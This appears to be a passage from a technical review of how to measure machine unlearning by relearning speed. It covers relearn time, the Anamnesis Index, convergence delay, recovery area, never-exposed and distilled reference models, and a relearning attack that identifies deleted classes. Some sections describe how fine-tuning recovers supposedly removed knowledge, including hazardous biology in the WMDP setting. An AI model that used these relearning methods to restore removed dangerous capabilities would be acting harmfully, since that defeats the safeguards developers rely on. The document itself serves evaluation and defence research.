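Relearning four times too fast and four times too slowly now get the same score. When the unlearned model's score falls during the run, the capped ratio is negative and has no sensible interpretation, while the symmetric score is 0. But the symmetric score is also 0 when one model gains a thousandth of a point and the other loses a thousandth, even though changes that small are probably noise.

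With the symmetric formula and 150 unlearned models, Lee and colleagues found scores of 0.899 for paraphrased probability, 0.770 for extraction strength, 0.234 for truth ratio and 0.203 for ROUGE. The stricter formula alone can't explain the low scores, because the symmetric score is always higher than the capped ratio when the unlearned model gains more than the retrained one, as in the first row of the table. Part of the difference from the earlier results must come from the models or the relearning runs, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be ranked together.

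Treating faster and slower relearning alike is reasonable for grading a metric, but less suitable for measuring retained knowledge. Relearning faster than a never-exposed model is evidence of retention, while relearning more slowly may be a sign of damage or of an obstacle to fine-tuning. Excess recovery, which is the unlearned model's recovery minus that of the never-exposed reference, distinguishes the two cases by its sign. At step 8, the excess is +0.27 for A and −0.15 for B. At step 64, it is −0.25 for A and +0.10 for B.

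### Relearn time and the Anamnesis Index

Relearn time measures how much further training an unlearned model needs to reach a fixed score. Li and colleagues, who set that score at the original model's accuracy, consider the measure easy to understand but a weak test.

One weakness of counting the steps to a target is that the count depends on a single crossing point, so changing the target can move a model from fastest to slowest. Counting only measured steps, A reaches 0.5 at step 2, and B and C reach it at step 16. If the target is 0.9, B reaches it at step 32 and C at step 64, but A never does.

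Full recovery is a particularly bad target. Li and colleagues report an observation by Chundawat and colleagues that an unlearned model may win back most of its accuracy very quickly and then take a long time over the last little bit. A strict target would make such a model look thoroughly unlearned. Chundawat and colleagues therefore accept any accuracy within α% of the original and compare the result with a retrained model:

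Anamnesis Index = relearn time of unlearned model / relearn time of retrained model

An index of 1 means both models take equally long. An index well below 1 suggests retained knowledge, and one well above 1 means the unlearned model relearns unusually slowly, which also distinguishes it from a model that never saw the data. The index still depends on the margin. With a margin of 10%, B has an index of 32/64, or 0.5, which looks like retention, but with a margin of 50%, its index is exactly 1.

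In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) measured relearn times for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after making it unlearn half of the images in one class. Their target was a loss on the forget set within 5% of the original model's, and they stopped counting after 30 epochs. The last column of the table adds the ratio of each average relearn time to the retrained model's, which is an Anamnesis Index with a margin on loss instead of accuracy.

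| Method | Errors on the forget set before relearning | Epochs to relearn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 9.5% | 17.33 ± 6.65 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers on the retain set | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent and descent combined | 14.0% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 1.1% | 4.33 ± 3.40 | 0.25 |
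| SCRUB | 12.5% | more than 30 | above 1.7 |

Three methods tie at a relearning time of exactly one epoch, although they left the model in different states. After fine-tuning of the last layers, the classifier still recognised every image it was supposed to forget, while after gradient ascent it got 61% of them wrong. An epoch here is a pass through about 2,500 images, with many weight updates, so counting in epochs hides any smaller difference in speed between the three methods. Counting updates would probably separate them.

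The results also varied a lot between trials. Each method had three trials, and if the counts are whole epochs, the 4.33 ± 3.40 for retraining the last layers corresponds to trials of 1, 3 and 9 epochs, and the retrained model's 17.33 ± 6.65 to trials of 8, 21 and 23. An evaluator who ran only one trial of each could have got a ratio as low as 1/23 (0.04), which is strong evidence of retention, or as high as 9/8 (1.13), which is no evidence of it.

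The retrained model's relearn time is surprisingly long, given that it already classified more than 90% of the forgotten images correctly. The likely reason is that its loss must come within 5% of the original model's loss, which was probably close to zero because the original model made no errors on these images. Reaching such a small loss requires a very close fit. If so, the relearn time mostly measures how long the model takes to become extremely confident, rather than when its classifications become correct.

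Models that never reach the target cause another problem. If one trial out of three is still short of it after 30 epochs, the average time to reach the target is unknown. Entering that trial as 30 understates the average, and leaving it out understates it even more. The median is safer because it is well defined as long as more than half the trials reach the target. Reporting how many trials never reached the target also helps.

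For the security question, relearn time has an advantage over the other summaries. If the target is the lowest score at which the skill becomes useful to an attacker, relearn time is the number of training steps an attack needs, which a developer can convert into a cost in money. The curve after that point hardly matters for this question.

### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid a target by adding up the model's error over the whole run. Write Φ(*t*) for the error on the forget set after *t* steps of relearning, and Φ* for the error of a model fully trained on that set. Then

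delay = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(*t*) − Φ*] d*t*

In practice, they estimate the delay by adding up Φ(*t*) − Φ* at every step from 0 to a final step *K*. A larger delay means slower relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl), they show that the error from stopping at *K* shrinks exponentially as *K* grows.

If the error is 1 minus the rescaled score, the delay is the area above the recovery curve. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives 24.1 for A, 16.6 for B and 22.1 for C. By this measure, A resists relearning better than a model that never saw the material, even though A needed only two steps to recover half of what it had lost.

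The delay depends on both how high the error starts and how slowly it falls. If the excess error starts at *E* and falls as *E* exp(−*rt*), the integral equals *E*/*r*, so doubling the initial error has the same effect as halving the speed of relearning. With an unbounded error such as the loss, a model that relearns quickly can therefore get a better score than one that relearns slowly. Suppose gradient ascent has raised one model's excess loss to 40, and three steps of relearning lower it to 8, then 1, then 0. Its delay is 40 + 8 + 1 = 49. Another model starts at 3 and improves by 0.1 per step, so it needs 30 steps to reach 0, but its delay is only 46.5.

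This matters because Tran and Woo also use the delay to design an unlearning method. Maximising it directly would mean simulating a relearning run again and again during unlearning, much as TAR does with its 64-step attacks. They work from an upper bound instead. For gradient descent on a convex loss with suitable step sizes, they show that

delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (*L* − *L**)

where *L* is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, *L** is the lowest loss that training on that set can reach, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss around the model's weights. The ratio λ₁/λ_d is called the condition number. When it is large, the loss surface resembles a long, narrow valley with steep walls. Gradient descent then has to take steps small enough for the walls, and moves slowly along the floor.

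Their method tries to raise both factors. Each update follows

*θ*ₜ = *αθ*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ*_random − *η*∇ᵣ + *cη*∇_f

Here *θ*_random is a fresh set of random weights, ∇ᵣ and ∇_f are the gradients on the retain and forget sets, and *η* is the learning rate. The last term is gradient ascent. Mixing in random weights pushes the model back towards an untrained state, where the condition number is usually higher. The gradient on the retain set limits the damage to everything else. The constants *α* and *c* control the strength of the mixing and the ascent.

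The derivation suggests a method but doesn't prove that it will work, because a larger upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger delay and the loss of a real neural network isn't convex. The experimental results are mixed. On image classifiers relearning by gradient descent, variants of the method combined a long delay with accuracy close to that of a retrained model. When they unlearned 30% of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, their average gap from the retrained model was 0.024 to 0.027, compared with 0.050 to 0.115 for four other methods. One of those, SALUN, also had a long delay, but its accuracy on the retain set was only 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. The ranking of methods stayed roughly the same across three learning rates, although small rates made the scores hard to tell apart.

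The result reversed for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Tran and Woo added gradient ascent, random weights or both to two existing methods for removing nudity. They then retrained the model on the removed material with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, because plain gradient descent can't train this model properly. All six combinations shortened the relearning delay, by about 1% to 5%. With one of the two methods, adding random weights cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, so the model appeared to have unlearned more, but it relearned slightly faster.

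Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam. That makes sense, since Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can partly make up for a bad condition number. So a method designed around gradient descent may offer little protection from an attacker who uses an ordinary modern optimiser. A delay measured with the optimiser the method was built for is weak evidence for the same reason as TAR's results on attacks it had trained against.

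### Recovery area

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, summarise the whole recovery curve with the area under it. Their score *p*ₜ is the average probability that the model gives to the forgotten answers at step *t*. They first rescale it:

*y*ₜ = (*p*ₜ − *p*₀) / (*p*_FT − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the unlearned model's score before the run and *p*_FT is the original model's score. At each point, *y*ₜ is the recovery rate so far. They measure it after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and treat the eight measurements as evenly spaced. With *y* renumbered from *y*₀ to *y*₇, the recovery area is

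(*y*₀/2 + *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*₆ + *y*₇/2) / 7

A value of 0 means no recovery. A value of 1 would require full recovery at the start, which is impossible because *y*₀ is always 0. For a model that never exceeds its original score, the highest possible area at these eight points is 6.5/7, or 0.93.

They used the recovery area to test CLReg, which is added to existing unlearning methods to push the model's internal representation of forgotten material away from that of retained material. The models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had unlearned 400 TOFU questions. Each relearning run trained on 40 of those questions, using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4. The score covered all 400 questions, so nine tenths of it came from questions that were not in the run.

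Most of the results concern SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original during unlearning. After SimNPO alone, the model regained 53% of the lost probability within 32 steps. The table gives the recovery area for three unlearning runs with different seeds.

| Seed | SimNPO | SimNPO with CLReg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.241 | −0.069 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.218 | −0.134 |
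| 2 | 0.324 | 0.224 | −0.100 |
| Mean | 0.329 | 0.228 | −0.101 |

CLReg reduced recovery with every seed, and a 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −0.18 to −0.02. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but three pairs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Tang and Khanna also varied the strength of CLReg, using one seed. The area was 0.212 at the weakest setting and 0.251 at the strongest, compared with 0.310 without CLReg. The area varied by 0.023 between seeds at a single strength, so one seed per setting isn't enough to show which setting is best. The results do suggest that damage to the model doesn't fully explain the low areas. The strongest settings made its answers to forgotten questions much less coherent, which could lower the area by itself, but the weakest setting gave the lowest area and slightly more coherent answers than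 plain SimNPO.

Adding CLReg to gradient difference cut the recovery area from 0.383 to 0.130. With NPO, the area rose from 0.068 to 0.077. Tang and Khanna say there is no room for improvement with NPO because the model hardly relearns.

The formula doesn't include a comparison with a model that never saw these authors. An area of 0.33 could consist entirely of retained knowledge, or a model that never saw them might score the same after learning from 40 questions about them. This matters less when comparing SimNPO with and without CLReg, because both versions are given the same questions. How easy the answers are to learn should then add similar amounts to both areas, unless CLReg itself makes learning harder. But 0.228 alone is not enough to tell how much knowledge is left.

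Another problem is that the denominator depends on the unlearned model's starting score. Suppose the original model scores 0.9. One unlearned model starts at 0.1, another at 0.5, and both reach 0.7 after relearning. The first has recovered 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, and the second 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The second looks more resistant, although it had forgotten less and reached the same final score. If a model has forgotten nothing, the denominator is zero.

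The recovery area measures only what came back during the attack and leaves out whatever the unlearning never suppressed, which matters when interpreting NPO's low areas. In Tang and Khanna's main results for Llama-3.2-3B, the model unlearned with NPO still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for SimNPO. (The relearning experiments used fresh runs, whose scores may differ a little.) Subtracting a reference's recovery area doesn't solve this problem, because the reference has its own starting score and so its own denominator. It is safer to calculate the excess from the unscaled scores as well, and to publish *p*₀ and *p*_FT for every model.

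### Steps or doublings

Treating the eight measurements as evenly spaced gives the interval from step 1 to step 2 the same weight as the interval from step 32 to step 64. Every interval after the first doubles the number of steps. Using the actual step numbers instead makes the last interval count 32 times as much as the first. This choice completely changes the result for the three invented models.

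| | Area with evenly spaced measurements | Excess over C | Area over actual steps | Excess over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | +0.17 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.35 | – | 0.65 | – |

With even spacing, A appears to have retained knowledge, and B relearns slightly more slowly than a model that never saw the material. Using actual steps reverses the sign of each model's excess, so B appears to have retained knowledge and A doesn't.

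With even spacing, the first eight steps make up 57% of the area. Over actual steps, they make up only 12.5%, and the second half of the run makes up 50%. Even spacing is therefore more sensitive when retained knowledge mostly leads to a quick early recovery, as it often does. Zhou's log-spaced average over an early part of the run similarly emphasizes early steps. Over actual steps, a slow learner has plenty of time to catch up, so an early lead barely affects the total. But an attacker has to spend compute on every step, so actual steps are the more natural scale for security.

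Even spacing makes the area depend on how often the evaluator measures. Adding one measurement at step 48, where B scores 0.98, raises B's area from 0.33 to 0.41, although the model and the run are the same. Plotting against the logarithm of the step number avoids this, because an extra measurement then splits an interval without adding weight. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight the first step should get.

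A single area can't describe both A and B well on any choice of axis, because the two curves have different shapes. A's curve might appear if unlearning had suppressed about 60% of the facts and removed the others. B's could come from an obstacle to fine-tuning that the run eventually overcame. Averaging over questions also hides detail, since A's final 0.65 could mean that 65% of the facts have returned completely or that every fact has returned in part. Separate curves for individual facts would distinguish these two possibilities.

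### An area measured in bits

Under certain conditions, the area under a loss curve has an exact meaning in information theory. Suppose a sender has a list of questions with their answers, a receiver has only the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, an efficient code can transmit that answer in about −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4.

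After each answer, the sender and the receiver train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. They then go on to the next question. The total length of the message is

length = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ₋₁)

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the *i*th question and answer, and *θ*ᵢ₋₁ are the weights after training on all the earlier pairs. On a plot with one bar per question, whose height is the loss in bits, the message length is the total area of the bars. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this scheme to measure how well neural networks compress data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a version of it to measure how easily a small classifier can extract grammatical information from a language model's activations.

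In relearning, a shorter message means the model needed less new information. Suppose Ilse Marrand is one of four invented novelists, each born in one of 16 towns. The evaluator retrains two models on the four birthplaces, using the same order for both. The table gives the probability each model assigns to each correct town just before training on it.

| Novelist | Unlearned model | Bits | Never-exposed model | Bits |
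|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Total | | 8 | | 14 |

The never-exposed model's small improvement is due to learnability. The first two towns are both in Estonia, so the model gives more weight to other Estonian towns. The unlearned model improves faster and saves 6 more bits, which means its predictions made the full set of answers 2⁶, or 64, times as probable as the never-exposed model's did.

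This reading holds only if the evaluator scores every answer before the model trains on it and counts each answer once. The loss has to be the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, without rescaling or smoothing. Both models must be trained on the same questions in the same order. The order affects the total, so it is sensible to average over several orders.

Neither of the other areas meets these conditions. Tang and Khanna average probabilities instead of their logarithms, rescale them, and score the same 400 questions eight times. Tran and Woo's delay can use the right kind of loss, but after the first step it measures that loss on examples the model has already trained on. Both results are still usable, but they can't be read as numbers of bits.

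Counting each answer only once also changes what the test measures. Ebbinghaus's savings come from learning the same list faster the second time. In the example, however, the score doesn't include how easily the model relearns Marrand's birthplace, only how training on it affects the model's prediction of the next novelist's birthplace. If unlearning had left each fact easy to relearn on its own, but relearning one didn't help with the others, the message would be no shorter than the never-exposed model's. The number of bits saved also depends on the training procedure, so it isn't the mutual information in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

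### Other figures called AUC

The recovery area is an "area under the curve", or AUC, and papers on unlearning use the same abbreviation for several unrelated quantities.

The most common one comes from membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attacker gives each example a score, based for instance on how confident the model is about it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. The curve in question is the ROC curve, which plots the attacker's correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off changes. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing, while a recovery area of 0.5 is a substantial recovery. Tang and Khanna report a membership figure alongside their recovery areas. It is called PrivLeak and compares the unlearned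 model's AUC with the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

No relearning takes place in this test, so a PrivLeak of zero is no guarantee that the recovery area will be small.

Dorna and colleagues use the area under an ROC curve (AUC) to evaluate metrics rather than unlearned models. They trained 30 models with the forget set and 30 without it, and calculated how well each metric separates the two groups. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, which means that in 79% of pairs with one model from each group, the model trained on the forget set had the higher ROUGE score.

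*UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) plots how much a model has forgotten against how useful it still is at successive points during unlearning. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off between the two, whereas a larger area under a relearning curve counts against the unlearning method.

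## Comparing with a model that never learned the material

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made a small image classifier unlearn one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then retrained it on five pictures from that class. With one unlearning method, the classifier needed 25 to 35 epochs to recognise 90% of the class's test pictures again. They also trained ten networks without the class, and none reached 90% in fewer than 44 epochs with the same number of pictures, so the unlearned classifier had a clear head start. Without this comparison, 25 to 35 epochs sounds slow, and a developer might offer it as evidence that the knowledge had gone.

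Those ten networks are never-exposed references. Calculating excess recovery or any of the ratios in the previous section requires at least one such reference. The table compares four unlearning methods with the ten networks.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
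| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forgotten class, POUR-D changes the network's internal representations, and Amnesiac trains the network on forgotten pictures with wrong labels. Before relearning, all four methods looked excellent because their classifiers recognised almost none of the forgotten pictures but at least 96.9% of the others.

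SSD and POUR-D give the best evidence of retained knowledge, because their models recovered sooner than any reference and kept more of their other abilities. The SCRUB model recovered even faster, in four or five epochs, but by then it misclassified every picture from the other nine classes. A network can recognise every aeroplane by labelling all pictures "aeroplane", so this recovery is weak evidence of what SCRUB had left in the weights.

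Amnesiac's failure to recover is just as hard to interpret. Yong and colleagues also froze each network and trained a new final layer on all the pictures with their original labels. The Amnesiac network then recognised 74.7% of the forgotten class, compared with 45.1% for a network never previously exposed to it and 98.2% for the original. So its activations still carried a good deal of information about the class, although five pictures weren't enough for the network to recognise it again.

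Mixing retained pictures into the relearning data, as *UnAct* (2026) does, is one way to prevent a collapse like SCRUB's. The paper tests its own unlearning method, also called UnAct, on a larger classifier with five forgotten pictures in each step. After five steps, accuracy on the forgotten class was 87.3% for UnAct, 33.6% for SSD and 0.0% for a retrained model. In another set of runs, with one forgotten picture per step, the retrained model's accuracy on the retained classes fell to between 4.4% and 40.6%. The paper draws no conclusion from these runs, but the drop in the retrained model, which serves as the reference, shows that the relearning run itself was doing the damage.

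### Retraining from scratch

Retraining on the retain set alone is the usual reference in unlearning research, and *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) calls it the gold standard. For small image classifiers it takes little compute, so anyone with the resources to develop unlearning methods at this scale can train references too. The ten CIFAR-10 references took 3,519 seconds (just under an hour) on one A100 graphics processor. The method that *Deep Unlearn* (2024) ranks best in a benchmark of image classifiers ran only 3.3 times faster than retraining on one dataset and 7.6 times faster on another.

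Each set of reference models works for only one forget set, so the evaluator has to train new ones for a request about different pictures. Any number of unlearning methods can share a set, though, and Yong and colleagues used theirs for seven.

The reference also has to match the original model in everything except the forgotten material. Yong and colleagues started both the original networks and the retrained references from weights they had pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. The references could already process photographs before they met the forgotten class. If the references had started from random weights, they would probably have learned more slowly, and all the unlearned models would have seemed to retain more than they did.

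### How many references are enough

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds relearn at different speeds, as the wide spread among Hsu and colleagues' three retrained classifiers showed.

Suppose an evaluator trains *n* references and then one more in the same way. Each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to relearn fastest, so the new one has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of beating all the others. An unlearned model that retained nothing would have the same chance, which sets a lower limit on how many references to train. The last column of the table shows how far the true standard deviation of relearn times could exceed the estimate (the upper end of a 95% interval), assuming the times are normally distributed.

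| References | Chance that another never-exposed model beats them all | True spread could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | unknown |
| 3 | 25% | 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 17% | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 19 | 5% | 1.5 times |

Judging a single unlearned model at the usual 5% significance level therefore requires 19 references. Repeating the unlearning as well, each time from a separately trained original model, is more efficient. Five unlearned models would all relearn faster than all five references by luck with a probability of only 1 in 252, and this comparison takes just ten relearning runs.

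By the same reasoning, if the runs were independent, SSD's three runs would all beat the ten references by luck only 1 time in 286. Two of POUR-D's runs took the first two places among 13, which would happen by luck about 4% of the time, but its third run never reached the target. The evidence for SSD is stronger, although POUR-D's successful runs were faster.

Even ten retrained reference networks can leave some doubt. Yong and colleagues compared an extra retrained network with their ten on six measures of internal similarity. It almost always fell within the normal range on five measures, but on the sixth it fell outside in 18% of resamplings. An unlearning method that matched retraining could also have failed that check.

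Some differences don't average out over seeds. *Deep Unlearn* reports a membership test that labelled 10% of the forgotten pictures as forgotten training data in all ten retrained networks, none of which had trained on them. Random guessing at even odds would have given this result for about 0.1% of the pictures. The test evidently tends to mistake certain pictures for training data, so an evaluator who studies individual examples needs to compare each example's result with its result in the reference networks.

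### Same outputs, different relearning

Most unlearned models behave differently from their references before relearning starts, which leaves some doubt about how to interpret any difference in relearning speed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the symmetric score, removed this doubt in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by first training a model to give the same outputs as its reference.

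They did this with two sets of small language models, which they trained from random weights so that they could control all of the models' training data.

| | Language task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | about 100 million weights | about 300 million weights |
| Retained skill | English | addition and subtraction |
| Forgotten skill | Korean | multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | all four operations mixed with English, about 100 million tokens |
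| Never-exposed model's training | 1 billion tokens of English | addition and subtraction mixed with extra English, about 100 million tokens |
| Score | loss on unseen text | accuracy on unseen problems |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Lee and colleagues call the never-exposed model the oracle. They used it as the teacher in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *i* a probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

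KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

One student started from the original model's weights, so it had already learned the skill to be forgotten, and another started from random weights. Both trained on the same mixture of retained and forgotten material, with the oracle's probabilities as the target. Both students' divergence from the oracle approached zero. The student already trained on Korean now predicted Korean text about as badly as the oracle, which had never read any, and made nearly the same mistakes.

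The team then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forgotten skill for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, measuring performance every five steps. The Korean run used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's pretraining data. The arithmetic run used about 2 million.

On both tasks, the student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights followed the oracle's curve closely. This order held at every learning rate, and when the team took the best result over all ten rates at each step, as an attacker would.

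This is the clearest evidence that relearning speed can reveal something that a model's behaviour doesn't show. The important difference between the students was their initial weights. Their starting scores were practically equal, so those can't explain the result. Exposure to Korean text during distillation can't explain it either, because the random student had the same exposure and didn't benefit from it.

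Two models can agree on every output and still learn at different speeds. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose last layer multiplies its activations *h* by a matrix *W*. If *Wz* = 0 for some vector *z*, then adding *z* to the activations of every forgotten example leaves the outputs unchanged, because *W*(*h* + *z*) = *Wh*.

They use this only to prove that identical outputs can hide different activations, but it also has a consequence for relearning. Suppose someone trains the last layer for one step on a forgotten example with activations *h*₁. The step changes the output for another example, *h*₂, by an amount proportional to *h*₁ · *h*₂. If both examples also contain *z*, at right angles to *h*₁ and *h*₂, the amount becomes proportional to

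*h*₁ · *h*₂ + ‖*z*‖²

If *h*₁ · *h*₂ is 1 and ‖*z*‖² is 3, the network learns four times as much about the other forgotten examples from each step on one of them as it would without the hidden vector *z*. The vector marks the examples as a group, which speeds up relearning even though the mark isn't visible in the outputs.

The oracle experiment does not fully control for the amount of training. In the language task, the original model had read twice as much text as the oracle before distillation began. It may have become better at learning languages in general, in which case some of its speed had nothing to do with Korean. Fine-tuning all the models on a third language that none of them had read would have tested this. The objection is weaker for the arithmetic task, because there the original model and the oracle had both trained for 1,000 steps. But after distillation, the student made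 from the original model had still trained for twice as many steps as the random student.

### A student distilled from the unlearned model

The random student relearned like the oracle, which suggests that an evaluator could make a reference model without filtering any training data, by distilling the unlearned model into a new model with random weights. The student would learn only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it would not pick up any knowledge that remains in the weights but doesn't show in those outputs.

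Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on forgotten text. In each case the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had imitated, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They proposed the student as a more robust replacement for the unlearned model, but comparing the two also measures how much of the unlearned model's head start was in its weights.

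Distillation requires much less labelling than filtering. The unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means checking all of it. Distillation doesn't save much computation, because the team trained each student for as many steps as the original model's pretraining.

A distilled student is also a less reliable baseline than an oracle, because the teacher's outputs can carry traces of what the teacher learned. Vahedifar and colleagues explain in their work on distillation that blanking out a deleted class in the teacher's outputs doesn't remove its influence, since the relative probabilities of the remaining classes still reflect it. If some of this knowledge reaches the student, both models have a head start in relearning, and the comparison understates how much the unlearned model retained.

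The student also copies the unlearning method's peculiarities. The original model's loss on Korean was 3.47, and random guessing over a vocabulary of around 256,000 tokens, the size Gemma models use, gives about 12.5. At the settings the team tried, MaxEnt raised the loss to between 11.3 and 12.4, while gradient difference raised it to between 30.6 and 35.1, far worse than guessing. A student that imitates such a teacher learns to make wrong predictions about Korean, so it differs from a model that never learned the language.

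Distillation works less well when the teacher was poorly unlearned. On arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the other students.

Lee and colleagues also describe a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

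*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *αβN*

*N* is random noise, *α* sets how much of the old weights to remove, and *β* scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model, with the undamaged one as its teacher. The team scores the result on a scale where 0 is the relearning performance of the unlearned model and 1 is that of a model trained on filtered data. More damage raised the score and lengthened the repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtered training while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The score at a given *α* differed between tasks. A value of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but slowing the relearning of arithmetic required at least 0.55. A reference model made with a low *α* would still contain much of the knowledge it is meant to lack.

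### Pretraining on filtered data

When a language model learns the material in pretraining, as with the biology tested by WMDP, the proper reference is a model pretrained on the same text without the relevant documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this kind of filtering in open-weight language models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, and argues that filtering makes them resistant to tampering.

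A filtered model should relearn more slowly than a suppressed one because the attacker has to teach it the subject, whereas a short relearning run on a suppressed model uncovers knowledge that is already there. Lee and colleagues saw this pattern in their small models, where filtering gave the flattest relearning curves and held up better over 500 steps than the unlearning methods alone.

This kind of resistance is limited, because a filtered model can still learn the material. With enough text and training steps, its curve will rise as it would for any new subject. Evaluators can use that curve over a long run to measure how learnable the material is. A developer who relies on filtering as a safeguard has to consider how much text and computing power an attacker can get.

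The filter can remove too little or too much. If it misses relevant documents, the reference model will already know some of the material, and the unlearned model will seem to retain less than it does. Relevant documents are easy to miss because the same knowledge appears in many forms. For example, *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A filter that removed the document but missed the lecture would leave most of the content in the training data.

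If the filter removes too much, the reference model never learns the ordinary biology that would have helped it learn the dangerous part. It will then learn the dangerous part slowly, so an unlearned model that kept its general biology will appear to have retained dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing skills that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English, whose documents are much easier to tell apart than harmless and harmful virology.

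The evaluator also has to decide whether to replace the filtered text. If it isn't replaced, as in the language task above, the reference model gets less training overall. Replacing it with other text, as in the arithmetic task, keeps the amount of training equal but gives the reference model extra training on something else.

### Classes the same model never saw

An evaluator can do without a separate reference model by testing whether one model learns a forgotten class faster than classes it has never seen. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025; not the team behind MCU), uses this comparison to identify the deleted class.

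In each trial they trained a classifier without five randomly chosen classes and then made it unlearn a sixth class. The attacker, who doesn't know which of the six the model was trained on, fine-tunes it on a small sample of each and counts the steps until accuracy on that class reaches 75%. The attack also penalises changes in the model's outputs on other pictures, to keep the model from collapsing. The attacker averages the count over four learning rates and guesses that the classes with low counts are the unlearned ones.

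Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of two datasets. The table gives some results for CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's images into 20 broad classes. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unlearned and unseen classes. Guessing would score 50%. For attacks on outputs, which use only the model's predictions, the table shows the better of two.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy on the unlearned class | Attack on outputs | Attack by relearning |
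|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 61.4% | 95.5% |
| SalUn | 3.1% | 67.4% | 95.3% |
| RUM | 2.9% | 61.5% | 85.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 64.7% | 71.0% |
| SCRUB | 1.6% | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| SFRon | 0.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |

The first row is a control that makes the other results credible. In a retrained model, the supposedly unlearned class is just another class the model has never seen, and the attack could do no better than guess. If relearning speed had depended mainly on which classes were easy, the attack should have failed on the unlearned models too.

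The random-labels method shows the gap between outputs and weights most clearly. The classifier got every picture of the unlearned class wrong and almost every retained picture right, but its relearning speed still revealed the class 95.5% of the time. Across ten existing unlearning methods and both datasets, the relearning attack beat the attacks on outputs in 17 of 20 cases and lost in the other three, two of which involved SFRon.

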